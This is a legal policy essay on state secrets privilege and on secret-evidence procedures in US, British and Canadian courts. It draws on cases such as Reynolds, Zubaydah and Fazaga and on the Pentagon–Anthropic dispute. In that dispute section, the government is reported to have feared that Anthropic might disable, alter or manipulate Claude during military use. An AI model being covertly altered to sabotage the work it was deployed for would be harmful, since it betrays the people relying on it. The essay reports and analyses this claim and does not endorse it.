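| The plaintiff cannot make a basic case without the secret evidence | Opponents of the Vietnam War could not show that the NSA had intercepted their messages (*Halkin v. Helms*) |
| The defendant needs the secret evidence for a valid defense | A man accused the FBI of refusing him a job because of his father's politics; judges privately examined the FBI's secret reason and found it lawful (*Molerio v. FBI*) |
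| The secret is so central that any trial might expose it | A covert CIA officer sued the agency for racial discrimination (*Sterling v. Tenet*) |

A federal appeals court used the last of these reasons in 2007 to end a lawsuit by Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who said the CIA had kidnapped him and held him in Afghanistan for five months before realizing it had the wrong man. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia, where his ordeal began, and found his account proved beyond reasonable doubt. It did so without the CIA's files, so the American court was probably too quick to conclude that nobody could try the case safely.

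### Lawsuits about secret contracts

An older rule stops some lawsuits before the judge considers any evidence. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a Civil War spy sued for money the government had allegedly promised him. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case because both sides had agreed to keep the spying secret, and a trial would inevitably reveal it. The Court applied the same rule in 2005 to two people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

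In 2011 the Court extended the rule to a dispute with defense contractors over a stealth aircraft. The government said the contractors had broken the contract, and the contractors had a plausible defense that depended on secret technology. The Court left both sides in the position they were in when they came to court.

A successful claim under *Reynolds* removes evidence from a case, while *Totten* rules out a trial altogether because the subject of the case is itself secret. The *Totten* rule is reasonably fair to spies and defense contractors, who know when they sign up that they may not be able to sue. *Brief for Professor Barry Siegel as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2021) criticizes government lawyers for since using similar reasoning against people who never agreed to any such limit, such as Americans whose calls the NSA intercepted.

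### The report on the B-29

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members.

According to Fisher (2007), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, the government at first withheld the report on ordinary administrative grounds, without mentioning state secrets. Then, at a hearing in August 1950, its lawyers produced a claim of privilege from the secretary of the air force, Thomas Finletter. He wrote that the plane had carried confidential equipment, and that disclosing its mission, or information about its operation or performance, would not be in the public interest.

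The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the Air Force to bring him the papers so that he could decide for himself. When it refused, he ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000 in total. An appeals court upheld his ruling and warned that a privilege this broad would be only a small step from one covering records that might embarrass officials.

The Supreme Court reversed this in March 1953, by 6 votes to 3, without reading the report. It said the widows had less need for the report because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows then settled for about three quarters of what Kirkpatrick had awarded.

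None of these courts knew that the Air Force had lowered the report's classification, which a judge would have learned by opening the file. Siegel discovered that the Air Force changed it from "secret" to "restricted" on September 14, 1950, a week before Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the report. The new label meant that the report was for official use and that its release would affect administrative privacy.

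The Air Force fully declassified the report in the 1990s. In February 2000 Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, searched the internet for the accident, found a man who sold old military accident reports, and bought this one. She expected to read about secret technology, but the report referred only a few times to "secret equipment", which newspapers had mentioned the day after the crash. Much of the rest described negligence. Nobody had fitted the heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, the crew had shut down a working engine by mistake, and nobody had told the civilians how to escape from the plane.

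Fisher points out another problem. The widows' lawyers had asked in writing whether the Air Force had prescribed any engine changes to prevent overheating, and the government had answered no.

### The attempt to reopen the case

In 2003 the families asked the Supreme Court to correct its ruling, arguing that the government had deceived the Court. The Court refused without giving a reason. The families then filed a new case in a lower court and lost in 2004. They lost their appeal in 2005, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

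The families took Finletter's statement as a claim that the report contained details of the secret mission or equipment, which was untrue. The government replied that he had said nothing specific about its contents. The trial judge in the new case thought that officials in 1950 had probably understood the danger better than anyone could half a century later, and that the report might have revealed something about Air Force engineering.

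Writing for the appeals court, Aldisert found a reasonable way to read the Air Force's statements as true. He noted that the report named the electronics squadron running the project and revealed that the project needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. Fisher answers that any bomber can drop bombs, and that the other details were hardly too sensitive for a judge to read in private.

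The families also had to meet a very demanding standard. According to FindLaw's *Herring v. US* (2005), they lost because they failed to show that the government had committed perjury. The judges wanted to protect the finality of old judgments, and called reopening one "a steep cliff-face to scale", as quoted in Federal Civil Practice Bulletin's *Third Circuit Articulates Its Definition of Fraud upon the Court* (2005). The families' defeat therefore doesn't show that the original claim of secrecy was sound.

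The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls the military's sworn statements false, which is a stronger claim than the families needed to make. Finletter's wording was probably vague enough to be literally true, because he described what was on the plane and left the judges to infer what was in the report. But it gave its readers a false impression, as the British claim about weapons ready in 45 minutes did. Kirkpatrick could have corrected that impression by reading the report.

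### Should judges defer?

Government lawyers say judges should give "utmost deference" to a claim of state secrets. Judges rarely have training in intelligence and cannot know what a foreign government has already learned. In *Halkin v. Helms* the judges also accepted the argument, which Pozen criticises, that harmless details can reveal a secret when pieced together. For example, a Soviet analyst in 1950 who already knew which laboratory supplied a certain electronics squadron might have learned something from seeing the squadron's name in an accident report. A judge could easily miss this. Wrongly releasing a document might also get an agent killed, which is worse than the harm to a plaintiff whose lawsuit is wrongly dismissed.

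These are good reasons for a judge to listen carefully to the department's explanation, but they don't justify refusing to read the document. Showing a document to a judge in private does not publish it. Siegel knows of no politically sensitive leak that came from the courts, though there have been many from the executive branch.

Officials also have a record of claiming too much secrecy. Judge Anthony Trenga surveyed 31 federal judges who had dealt with state secrets claims and found that they often thought the government had classified more than it should. Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, told the courts that publication would put national security in grave and immediate danger. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen a trace of such a threat, and that people who classify documents mostly worry about embarrassment.

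The privilege also gives the government an advantage that it lacks when it prosecutes someone. Fisher explains that prosecutors who withhold evidence a defendant needs may have to drop the charge. When the government is sued, it can withhold evidence the plaintiff needs and still win. Fisher would allow judges to do what Kirkpatrick did and rule against the government if it refuses to show them the document.

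The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2025), filed in a later case, answers that the government can choose whether to prosecute but not whether to be sued. Under Fisher's rule, it argues, anyone with a plausible complaint about a secret program could force officials to choose between showing the evidence and paying damages. That is a fair objection to giving the document to the plaintiff, but a much weaker one when only the judge is asking to read it.

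### Counting the rulings

Siegel reports that the government used the privilege 5 times in the 23 years after *Reynolds* and 62 times in the next 24. Cassman compiled more than 300 cases in *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe* (2015) and found that claims became much more common after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In cases where the government was a party, however, judges upheld and rejected them at roughly the same rates as before.

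Judges seemed more skeptical of privilege claims in cases about unlawful searches and surveillance than in most other cases. Criminal defendants had particular difficulty defeating a claim, especially after 2001. This is a reason to doubt that the rule Fisher describes, which requires prosecutors to share the evidence or drop the charge, protects defendants as well in practice as it should. In disputes between private parties, judges after 2001 mostly avoided ruling on the privilege.

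Cassman concluded that the data revealed no obvious abuse by officials or judges, though he was troubled by how often judges upheld the claims. But a count of rulings could hardly reveal abuse, because a high success rate might mean either that officials make only good claims or that judges approve bad ones without examining them. A count would record *Reynolds* only as a claim that the Supreme Court upheld, and nobody outside the government could have known anything was wrong with it until the report came out.

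Such counts also miss people who never sue. Someone who doesn't know the government is reading their messages has no reason to hire a lawyer, and someone who does know may give up after seeing what happened to El-Masri. Cases that settle before a judge rules are missing too.

### The Justice Department's 2009 promise

In September 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced limits on the government's use of the privilege. The government would use it only to prevent significant harm to national defense or foreign relations, and would ask courts to exclude no more information than necessary. It would not use the privilege to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. A department that wanted to claim the privilege had to send its evidence to the Justice Department, where a committee of senior officials would review it before the attorney general decided.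 If a claim stopped a court from hearing a credible accusation of wrongdoing, the Justice Department would refer the accusation to an inspector general.

Under the policy, an agency trying to hide an embarrassment had to get past several people before it could claim the privilege in court, but they all worked for the government, and no plaintiff could enforce the policy. A case that tested the policy began in 2005, when police at San Francisco airport detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the no-fly list. She sued. In 2013 Holder claimed the privilege himself and assured the judge, William Alsup, that he was not hiding an administrative error. Alsup let the case go to trial anyway. It turned out that an FBI agent had put her on the list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form.

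Holder may have wanted to protect the workings of the watch list, a legitimate aim. But an official can use the same claim of secrecy to protect a real secret and to hide a mistake, and the department's internal review did not distinguish between the two.

### Zubaydah: a secret that everyone knows

Abu Zubaydah was the first suspected al-Qaeda member to enter the CIA's secret detention program, and he is still held at Guantánamo Bay. Polish prosecutors were investigating whether Polish officials had helped the CIA hold and torture him in Poland. He asked an American court to let him question two former contractors who had helped design the interrogations.

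Much of this was already public. The European Court of Human Rights had found that Poland cooperated with the CIA, and a former Polish president had acknowledged the site. An American appeals court therefore held that a fact must be secret to qualify as a state secret, and told the trial judge to try to separate what the contractors could safely say from the rest.

In March 2022 the Supreme Court reversed this decision. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that an insider's confirmation, unlike press speculation, removes nearly all doubt. Because the contractors had been so central to the program, their answers would amount to confirmation by the CIA itself, and foreign intelligence services might stop trusting the agency if it broke its promises. That loss of trust is a real harm even when the fact is well known, since a foreign government that can still deny its role may be willing to cooperate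 again.

The need to keep the location secret does not explain why the whole request had to fail. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location could stay secret but would have let Abu Zubaydah ask about his treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that courts should not pretend not to know something the public had known for years. They suggested using code words for the country, which would have met Breyer's main concern. The ruling was narrow, and the justices did not agree on how much deference to give the government.

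### Fazaga: can secret evidence win a case?

Yassir Fazaga and two other Muslims in Southern California sued the FBI for sending a paid informant, Craig Monteilh, to spy on their communities. They said the FBI had chosen its targets because of their religion. The government answered that its investigations had proper grounds, but that the grounds were secret.

The case first reached the Supreme Court over the 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance, which requires judges in some disputes to read surveillance files privately and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. An appeals court had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege in such cases. In March 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because Congress had not mentioned the privilege in the law. Elsea and Liu expect the same reasoning to apply to other laws that let judges read secret evidence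 in private.

The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled again in December 2024. It accepted that the evidence was privileged but would not dismiss the claims merely because the government needed secrets to defend itself. Before dismissing them, a judge would have to examine the secret evidence and find that the defense was valid.

Imagine that the FBI's file on one of the men contains only an anonymous letter accusing him of praying too often. Under the government's preferred rule, the case ends if the FBI offers a defense in good faith and needs the file to make it. Under the appeals court's rule, a judge reads the file, sees that it is worthless as a defense and lets the case continue. The government objected that this would use privileged evidence to decide who wins, in a process that even the appeals court called "unorthodox". The plaintiffs also could not see the file or argue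 about what it meant, unless the court found some substitute, such as having a lawyer with a security clearance read it for them.

The Supreme Court did not settle the question. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government had asked the justices to decide it or, failing that, to send the case back because Monteilh had changed his story. He now said he had organized the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI and that most of his earlier statements were false. The plaintiffs replied that his new account came in unsworn letters and that there was no reason to believe it.

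On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling, according to the docket for *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2025). It told the appeals court to return the case to the trial court for reconsideration "in light of recent factual developments" and the government's motion to dismiss. The FBI's files might show which of Monteilh's stories is true, but the privilege covers the files on who the targets were and why the FBI chose them.

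The order did not decide whether the appeals court was right about the privilege. The Supreme Court still has not decided whether a judge must test a secret defense before ending a case because of it. In 2022, it also left open whether people who sue the government can use the surveillance law's private review procedure.

### Abrego Garcia: "take my word for it"

Judges can demand a lot from the government within the existing rules. In March 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who lived in Maryland, to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had barred his deportation there. The government admitted that this was an "administrative error". Judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to facilitate his return, and the Supreme Court largely upheld her order in April.

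Xinis then asked what officials had done to obey. They refused to answer many of her questions, citing state secrets among other privileges, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that disclosure would harm foreign relations. At a hearing on May 16, Xinis complained that the government's explanation had no details and was basically "take my word for it".

The government had made the formal claim that *Reynolds* requires, but Xinis wanted to know how the answers could do harm. She had good reason to press, because Abrego Garcia's lawyers could learn only from the government whether it was complying with her order. Officials could have a good reason to keep a negotiation with El Salvador confidential, but they would still have to explain that reason to her. The government brought Abrego Garcia back on June 6 to face criminal charges, before any higher court had reviewed the claim of privilege.

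### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic shows what a judge can do when the government has to defend its reasons and not just their secrecy. In that dispute, which was not a state secrets case, the government cited national security but gave the court the file it said it had based its decision on.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The law he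 used defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined the file in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. According to the memo, Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation, but the file contained no explanation of how it could do so. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access or change a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

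The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin compared this with what officials were doing at the time. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and broken the law on supply chain risks. Ahmadi (2026) reported in *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic* that she canceled the designation and barred the government from enforcing the measures.

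Lin's rulings did not settle the dispute. In April, Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that the government had appealed her temporary order from March, and Fortune (2026) expected it to fight the August ruling as well. The Pentagon had also made a second designation under a different law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, that court refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quoted the court's reluctance to take over "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtains AI during a war.

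On September 25 the same court upheld the second designation by 2 votes to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought it was the defense secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

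The two courts were applying different laws, but they also differed in how much evidence they wanted. Katsas was concerned about how Anthropic might design a model, and the company's inability to change one after delivery does not resolve that concern. Lin's order partly addresses it by noting that the Pentagon and outside companies test each new model before using it, and that the government's file contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden flaw. A judge who gives the Pentagon more deference can accept the fear as reasonable without that explanation.

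Lin might have had a much harder case if the Pentagon had claimed that its technical evidence was a state secret. Elsea and Liu describe a lawsuit that nearly raised this problem. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The department said it had based the order on unclassified information but had also seen classified information that supported the order. Kaspersky sued, and the courts dismissed the case on other grounds.

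If the government had claimed the privilege, the judge would have had only bad options. The judge could have ruled on the order without some of the evidence behind it, or sent it back to the department for a new decision. The judge could also have dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without the secret evidence, and the company would have lost without learning what that evidence was.

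## Using secret evidence in court without showing it to the other side

The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a case, so the judge must decide without it or end the case. The United States, Britain and Canada also have procedures that let a court consider secret evidence. In an American criminal trial, the defendant may get a substitute for the secret document. In Britain and Canada, the judge can read the document itself and hear arguments about it from a security-cleared lawyer, who mostly cannot discuss it with the person it concerns.

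### Graymail and the Act of 1980

In the 1970s, American prosecutors sometimes dropped a case because they could not tell which secrets would come out at the trial. Some defendants exploited this by threatening to disclose classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2012) explains that concern about such threats, known as graymail, led Congress to pass the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980. Some defendants did need classified information for their defense. For example, an intelligence officer accused of lying about an operation may have to describe the operation to show that he told the truth.

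The Act moves disputes over classified information to before the trial. The Justice Department's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* describes the first three steps below, and the fourth applies if those three fail.

1. **Notice.** The defendant tells the prosecution in writing exactly which classified information he expects to disclose. If he does not, the judge may stop him from using it, as the U.S. Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* provides.
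2. **Hearing.** The judge decides whether each item is relevant and admissible. The hearing is private if the attorney general certifies that a public one could expose secrets, but the defense takes part.
3. **Substitution.** The government may offer a summary of an admissible item, or a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge must accept the offer if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
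4. **Sanction.** If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges. If that would go too far, the judge can drop only some of them, exclude a witness's testimony or decide the disputed point against the government.

Suppose a former officer, charged with stealing $50,000, says he paid it to a secret agent on orders. The government could admit, without naming the agent, that his superiors told him to pay an agent that sum. But if prosecutors say the agent never got the money, the officer may need the agent's testimony, and the admission would not be enough.

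A defendant cannot stop a prosecution by threatening to reveal a secret that has nothing to do with the charge, because the judge will rule it inadmissible at the hearing. If the secret is relevant, the government can keep it secret only by giving up some or all of its case. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to press the agency that owns the secret to declassify it or agree to an accurate summary.

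This incentive disappears when the government doesn't mind losing. Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, faced charges of lying to investigators about secret supplies for the Contras. He wanted to use classified information about CIA activities there to show that his statements were true. The judge found the proposed substitutes inadequate, Attorney General Dick Thornburgh refused to allow disclosure, and the judge dismissed the case in November 1989. Lawrence Walsh, the independent prosecutor, objected that much of what Thornburgh was protecting was already public. Thornburgh may have been sincere, but the Act let an administration end the prosecution of one of its own officers by insisting on secrecy.

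The Act can also be unfair to defendants. Even before the defense gives notice, prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defense present, for permission to withhold or summarize classified documents that they would otherwise have to hand over. The judge then has to guess what would help a defense that may not have been worked out yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) lists the rights the Act may affect, including the rights to a public trial and to confront witnesses.

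Prosecutors may not show the jury a secret document that they have kept from the defendant. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge had wrongly allowed this in the case of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, whom a jury had convicted of conspiring with al-Qaeda. The court still upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong.

### Closed hearings in British civil courts

In British civil cases, ministers have long been able to ask a judge to exclude sensitive evidence under a rule called public interest immunity. Neither side can then use that evidence. In 2011, in a suit by former Guantánamo detainees against the security services, the Supreme Court held that judges could not hear secret evidence from one side in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. The government, which had already paid to settle the detainees' claims, argued that it was having to pay people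 whose accusations it might have been able to rebut, and that the real choice was "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all".

Parliament accepted this argument in the Justice and Security Act 2013, over strong objections. Its own Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded, in *Legislative Scrutiny*, that many cases needed the procedure. Fifty of the lawyers with experience of secret hearings in other courts told Parliament that the government had still not made its case, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012).

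The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Duncan Ouseley, reviews the Act's first five years and describes how the procedure works. A party, usually a minister, asks a senior court to declare that the case may involve closed material, meaning evidence that would damage national security if the other side saw it. The judge must also find that the declaration serves the "fair and effective administration of justice". The lawyers then argue over the documents one by one. If disclosing a document would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold it, however much the claimant needs it, unless the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights requires disclosure. Part of the trial may then take place in secret, and the judge may write one judgment for the public and another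 that the claimant never sees.

Sometimes the judge refuses permission to withhold a document. The government may still keep it secret, but then cannot rely on it, and the judge may make the government concede a point that the document would have helped the claimant prove. The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld a document after the judge refused permission.

This is much like the American sanction, except that once a British judge agrees that a document should stay secret, the government can still use it against the other side. An American prosecutor cannot use such a document against the defendant without providing a substitute, so American prosecutors have more reason to write a good summary.

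### What a special advocate can do

When the claimant and their lawyers have to leave the room, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues for the claimant's interests. Special advocates can press for more disclosure, cross-examine officials, call evidence and argue about the law.

A special advocate can talk freely with the claimant until the government hands over the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the judge's permission to send the claimant almost any message, and the government sees the proposed wording first and may object. A question such as "Where were you on the evening of March 14?" could reveal part of the secret to the claimant and would show the government what the advocate was planning to argue. The claimant may still write to the advocate, who can acknowledge the letter but not answer it. When there are two special advocates, the government sometimes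 gives the material to only one at first, so the other can keep talking to the claimant.

Ouseley's report shows how much this limits the defense of a claimant's interests. Special advocates had called expert witnesses in one case, but he knew of no case in which an ordinary witness had testified for a claimant in a closed hearing.

Companies can also be excluded from hearings that concern them. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance under its own rules, held a hearing about Apple in September 2026. The government did not want to confirm or deny publicly that it had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order that can require a company to maintain the means to give officials access to data. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describe a public session, a private one that excluded the campaign groups bringing a similar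 claim, and a closed one that excluded Apple too. The tribunal's own counsel argued on behalf of those excluded. Apple presumably knows whether it has received a notice, so the closed session was probably about why the government wanted to keep the answer secret.

### The duty to disclose the gist

A special advocate who cannot question the client about secret evidence may miss an answer that the client could easily have given. In *A v United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in a case brought by foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without charge after the September 11 attacks. The Court accepted that special advocates could make up for some secrecy, but only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions. A man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between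 stated dates can offer an alibi, but he can do much less to answer a general claim that he belongs to a terrorist group. The Court found that four of the detainees had received too little information. Two of them knew that the government accused them of raising money, but not what connected the money to terrorism.

In June 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling in *AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. It held that the government had to give the suspects the gist, a summary of the essential allegations, even if this revealed sensitive information. The government then revoked the orders against AF and others rather than disclose more.

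Not everyone has this right. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who said the Home Office had discriminated against him by withdrawing his security clearance. Judges have usually held that people who sue under the 2013 Act don't have it either. These claimants often receive a gist if the government can write one safely, but they aren't entitled to one if disclosing even the essential allegation would cause damage.

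An invented example shows how much a gist can help. The government wants to deport Daniel because an informant reported seeing him give £4,000 to a terrorist recruiter in a café in Leeds at 7 p.m. on March 14. The file names the informant, Daniel's former business partner. Daniel was in hospital that evening.

| What the government gives Daniel | What he learns | What he can challenge |
|---|---|---|
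| The full file | The date, place, sum and informant | He can produce the hospital record, explain the informant's grudge and have his lawyer question the informant |
| A gist: "In March you gave money to a terrorist recruiter in Leeds" | The accusation, the month and the city | He can deny it, account for his money and list where he was in March, but he cannot attack the informant |
| Nothing except "You are a danger to national security" | That the government suspects him of something | He can deny it and call people to vouch for his character |

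If Daniel sees only the gist, he might mention the hospital when he lists where he was in March. His special advocate, who has read the file, would then see that the report must be wrong. If Daniel learns nothing, the advocate can still argue that one informant is weak evidence, but may never find out about the hospital or the grudge. Adding "on March 14" to the gist would probably settle the matter. But the officials who write the gist don't know that Daniel was in hospital, so they can't tell that the date matters more to him than the city.

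### Canada after Charkaoui

Canadian ministers can sign a security certificate declaring that a noncitizen is a danger to the country. A Federal Court judge reviews the certificate, partly on secret evidence, and if the judge finds it reasonable, it becomes a deportation order. Before 2008, nobody argued for the noncitizen in the secret part of the review. Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, challenged this process. In February 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held it unconstitutional, because a judge who heard only the government's side could not be sure of having all the facts. The Court gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament added special advocates, with limits on their contact with the noncitizen similar to Britain's.

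The government then signed new certificates against five men:

| Man | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adil Charkaoui | The ministers withdrew evidence after a judge ordered more disclosure, and she quashed the certificate in 2009 |
| Hassan Almrei | A judge found the certificate unreasonable in 2009 |
| Mahmoud Jaballah | A judge found the certificate unreasonable in 2016 |
| Mohamed Harkat | A judge upheld the certificate in 2010, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2014 |
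| Mohamed Mahjoub | A judge upheld the certificate in 2013 |

Judges had upheld earlier certificates against Almrei and Jaballah when there were no special advocates. This suggests the advocates made a difference, though five cases are very few and the evidence had also changed. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that Canada's intelligence service must stop destroying its interview notes, because a judge could not check a summary without them. In Harkat's case, the service failed to tell the court about doubtful results from an informant's lie-detector test. When this came out, the judge gave the special advocates the informant's file.

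The United States has had a court for deportation cases that rely on secret evidence since 1996, but the government did not use it until July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* explains that the judge reads the evidence alone and must approve a summary of it "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If a second version of the summary is still inadequate, the hearing generally ends. The British rule for control orders is similar.

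The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's first case was against Nazira Haji Zada, a permanent resident from Afghanistan who lived in Texas. The government accused her of a role in a plot for which her son and son-in-law had already been convicted. Much of the evidence was classified, but the judge, Joan Ericksen, pressed prosecutors into describing some of it publicly, according to Michigan Public's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court holds its first-ever hearing after 30 years* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) objects that the accused cannot challenge evidence even if officials obtained it unlawfully. Dawgert (2026), in *How the ATRC Could Be Good for the U.S. Immigration System*, shares some of these concerns but thinks the court could be more legitimate than ordinary immigration proceedings. The Justice Department announced Haji Zada's removal on September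 11, six weeks after the first hearing, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court Has Its First Case* (2026).

### The British record

British courts received 54 applications for closed procedures in the Act's first five years. Nineteen were in Northern Ireland, and many of those concerned informers during the decades of conflict there. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 applications in the year to June 2025. Judges made 16 declarations that year, some of them on older applications, and revoked none. Ouseley thought refusals were rare because officials were applying only in suitable cases. The test may also be easy to pass, since a judge can make the declaration before seeing all the secret material.

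The government wanted the Act so it could fight damages claims, but none went to trial in the first five years. Nearly all settled, often after the argument over disclosure but before the claimant had received anything new. Ouseley thought these settlements were probably better informed than they would have been without the Act. But because claimants had not seen the government's secret evidence, he recommended that special advocates be able to take part in settlement talks.

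Closed evidence has also helped people who challenged the government. In 2019, campaigners against the arms trade won an appeal over sales to Saudi Arabia. Ouseley concluded that without the closed material, the court would have presumed that officials had acted properly.

The procedure is slow. In one Northern Irish case about wrongful arrest, the police applied for a closed procedure in January 2016, and the court dismissed the claims in 2025.

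Special advocates have complained for years about how the government runs the system. Thirty-three of them signed a submission to Ouseley's review, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). The review had started nearly three years late. Ouseley agreed that they needed more staff and training, especially in Northern Ireland, and a searchable database of closed judgments. By May 2024 the government had not discussed with them how to carry out his recommendations, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The Law Gazette reported that 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, had told the attorney general they would accept no new cases until the government fixed the problems.

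Later that month, the government replied to the review in the Ministry of Justice's *The Government response to the independent report*, which maintained that the procedure properly balances fair and open justice with national security. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), a special advocate, expressed his "profound disappointment" that the government had rejected some important recommendations.

Ouseley found no evidence that officials had used the Act to hide wrongdoing when no real security interest was at stake. He could read closed judgments, so his opinion carries some weight, but few others will be able to check it. He advised against publishing closed judgments even after their secrets have become harmless, partly because losing parties might try to reopen their cases. The families of the men killed in the 1948 B-29 crash could question the Air Force's claim of secrecy only because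 they eventually read the accident report, whereas a British claimant who loses because of a false intelligence report may never learn what it said.

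## Disclosure after the event, and consequences for those responsible

A historian, an inquiry or a leaker may later expose the secret evidence that officials relied on. That prospect could make officials more careful, but only if they think exposure is likely to come while they still have something to lose.

| Route | Who starts it | How long it takes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed declassification | Nobody; the date arrives | 25 years for most US records of historical value, often longer | The agency that owns the record, by claiming an exemption |
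| Public inquiry | Usually the government | Five months for Britain's Butler review, seven years for its Iraq Inquiry | Ministers who refuse to hold one, or officials who control what it may publish |
| Protected internal complaint | An employee or contractor | About three weeks to reach Congress, if everyone keeps to the law | An inspector general who finds it not credible, or an agency head who sits on it |
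| Resignation | The official | A day | Nobody, but the official must still keep the secrets |
| Leak | Anyone with access | Days to decades | The government can deter leakers but can rarely stop publication |

### Waiting for the date

Under the US order on classification, an official who classifies a document normally sets a date for its declassification, up to 25 years away. Records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the 25th year unless the agency claims an exemption, for example because a record would identify a human source. Exempt records can stay secret for 50 or even 75 years. Britain sends most government records to its National Archives after 20 years, but its intelligence agencies can keep theirs.

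Releasing records decades later is valuable to historians, but it seems unlikely to restrain anyone in office. A classified record of the February 2026 decision to attack Iran would come up for automatic release at the end of 2051, when Donald Trump would be 105, and even then it might not appear. The State Department's official history of US policy toward Iran in the early 1950s, published in 1989, left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup. Historians protested, and in 1991 Congress ordered the department to make its official histories accurate and publish them within 30 years of the events. The fuller volume on the coup came out in 2017, 48 years after the death of Eisenhower, who was president during the coup.

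### Chilcot's access to the papers

A public inquiry can report much sooner, if the government agrees to hold one. After the invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair's government resisted an independent inquiry into the intelligence, and the House of Commons voted against one three times in 2003. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), this position became untenable in early 2004, once President Bush had decided to set up his own commission. Blair then appointed Lord Butler to lead a review that covered only the intelligence. Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, announced the much broader Iraq Inquiry in June 2009, after Britain's main military mission had ended, with the retired civil servant John Chilcot as its chairman.

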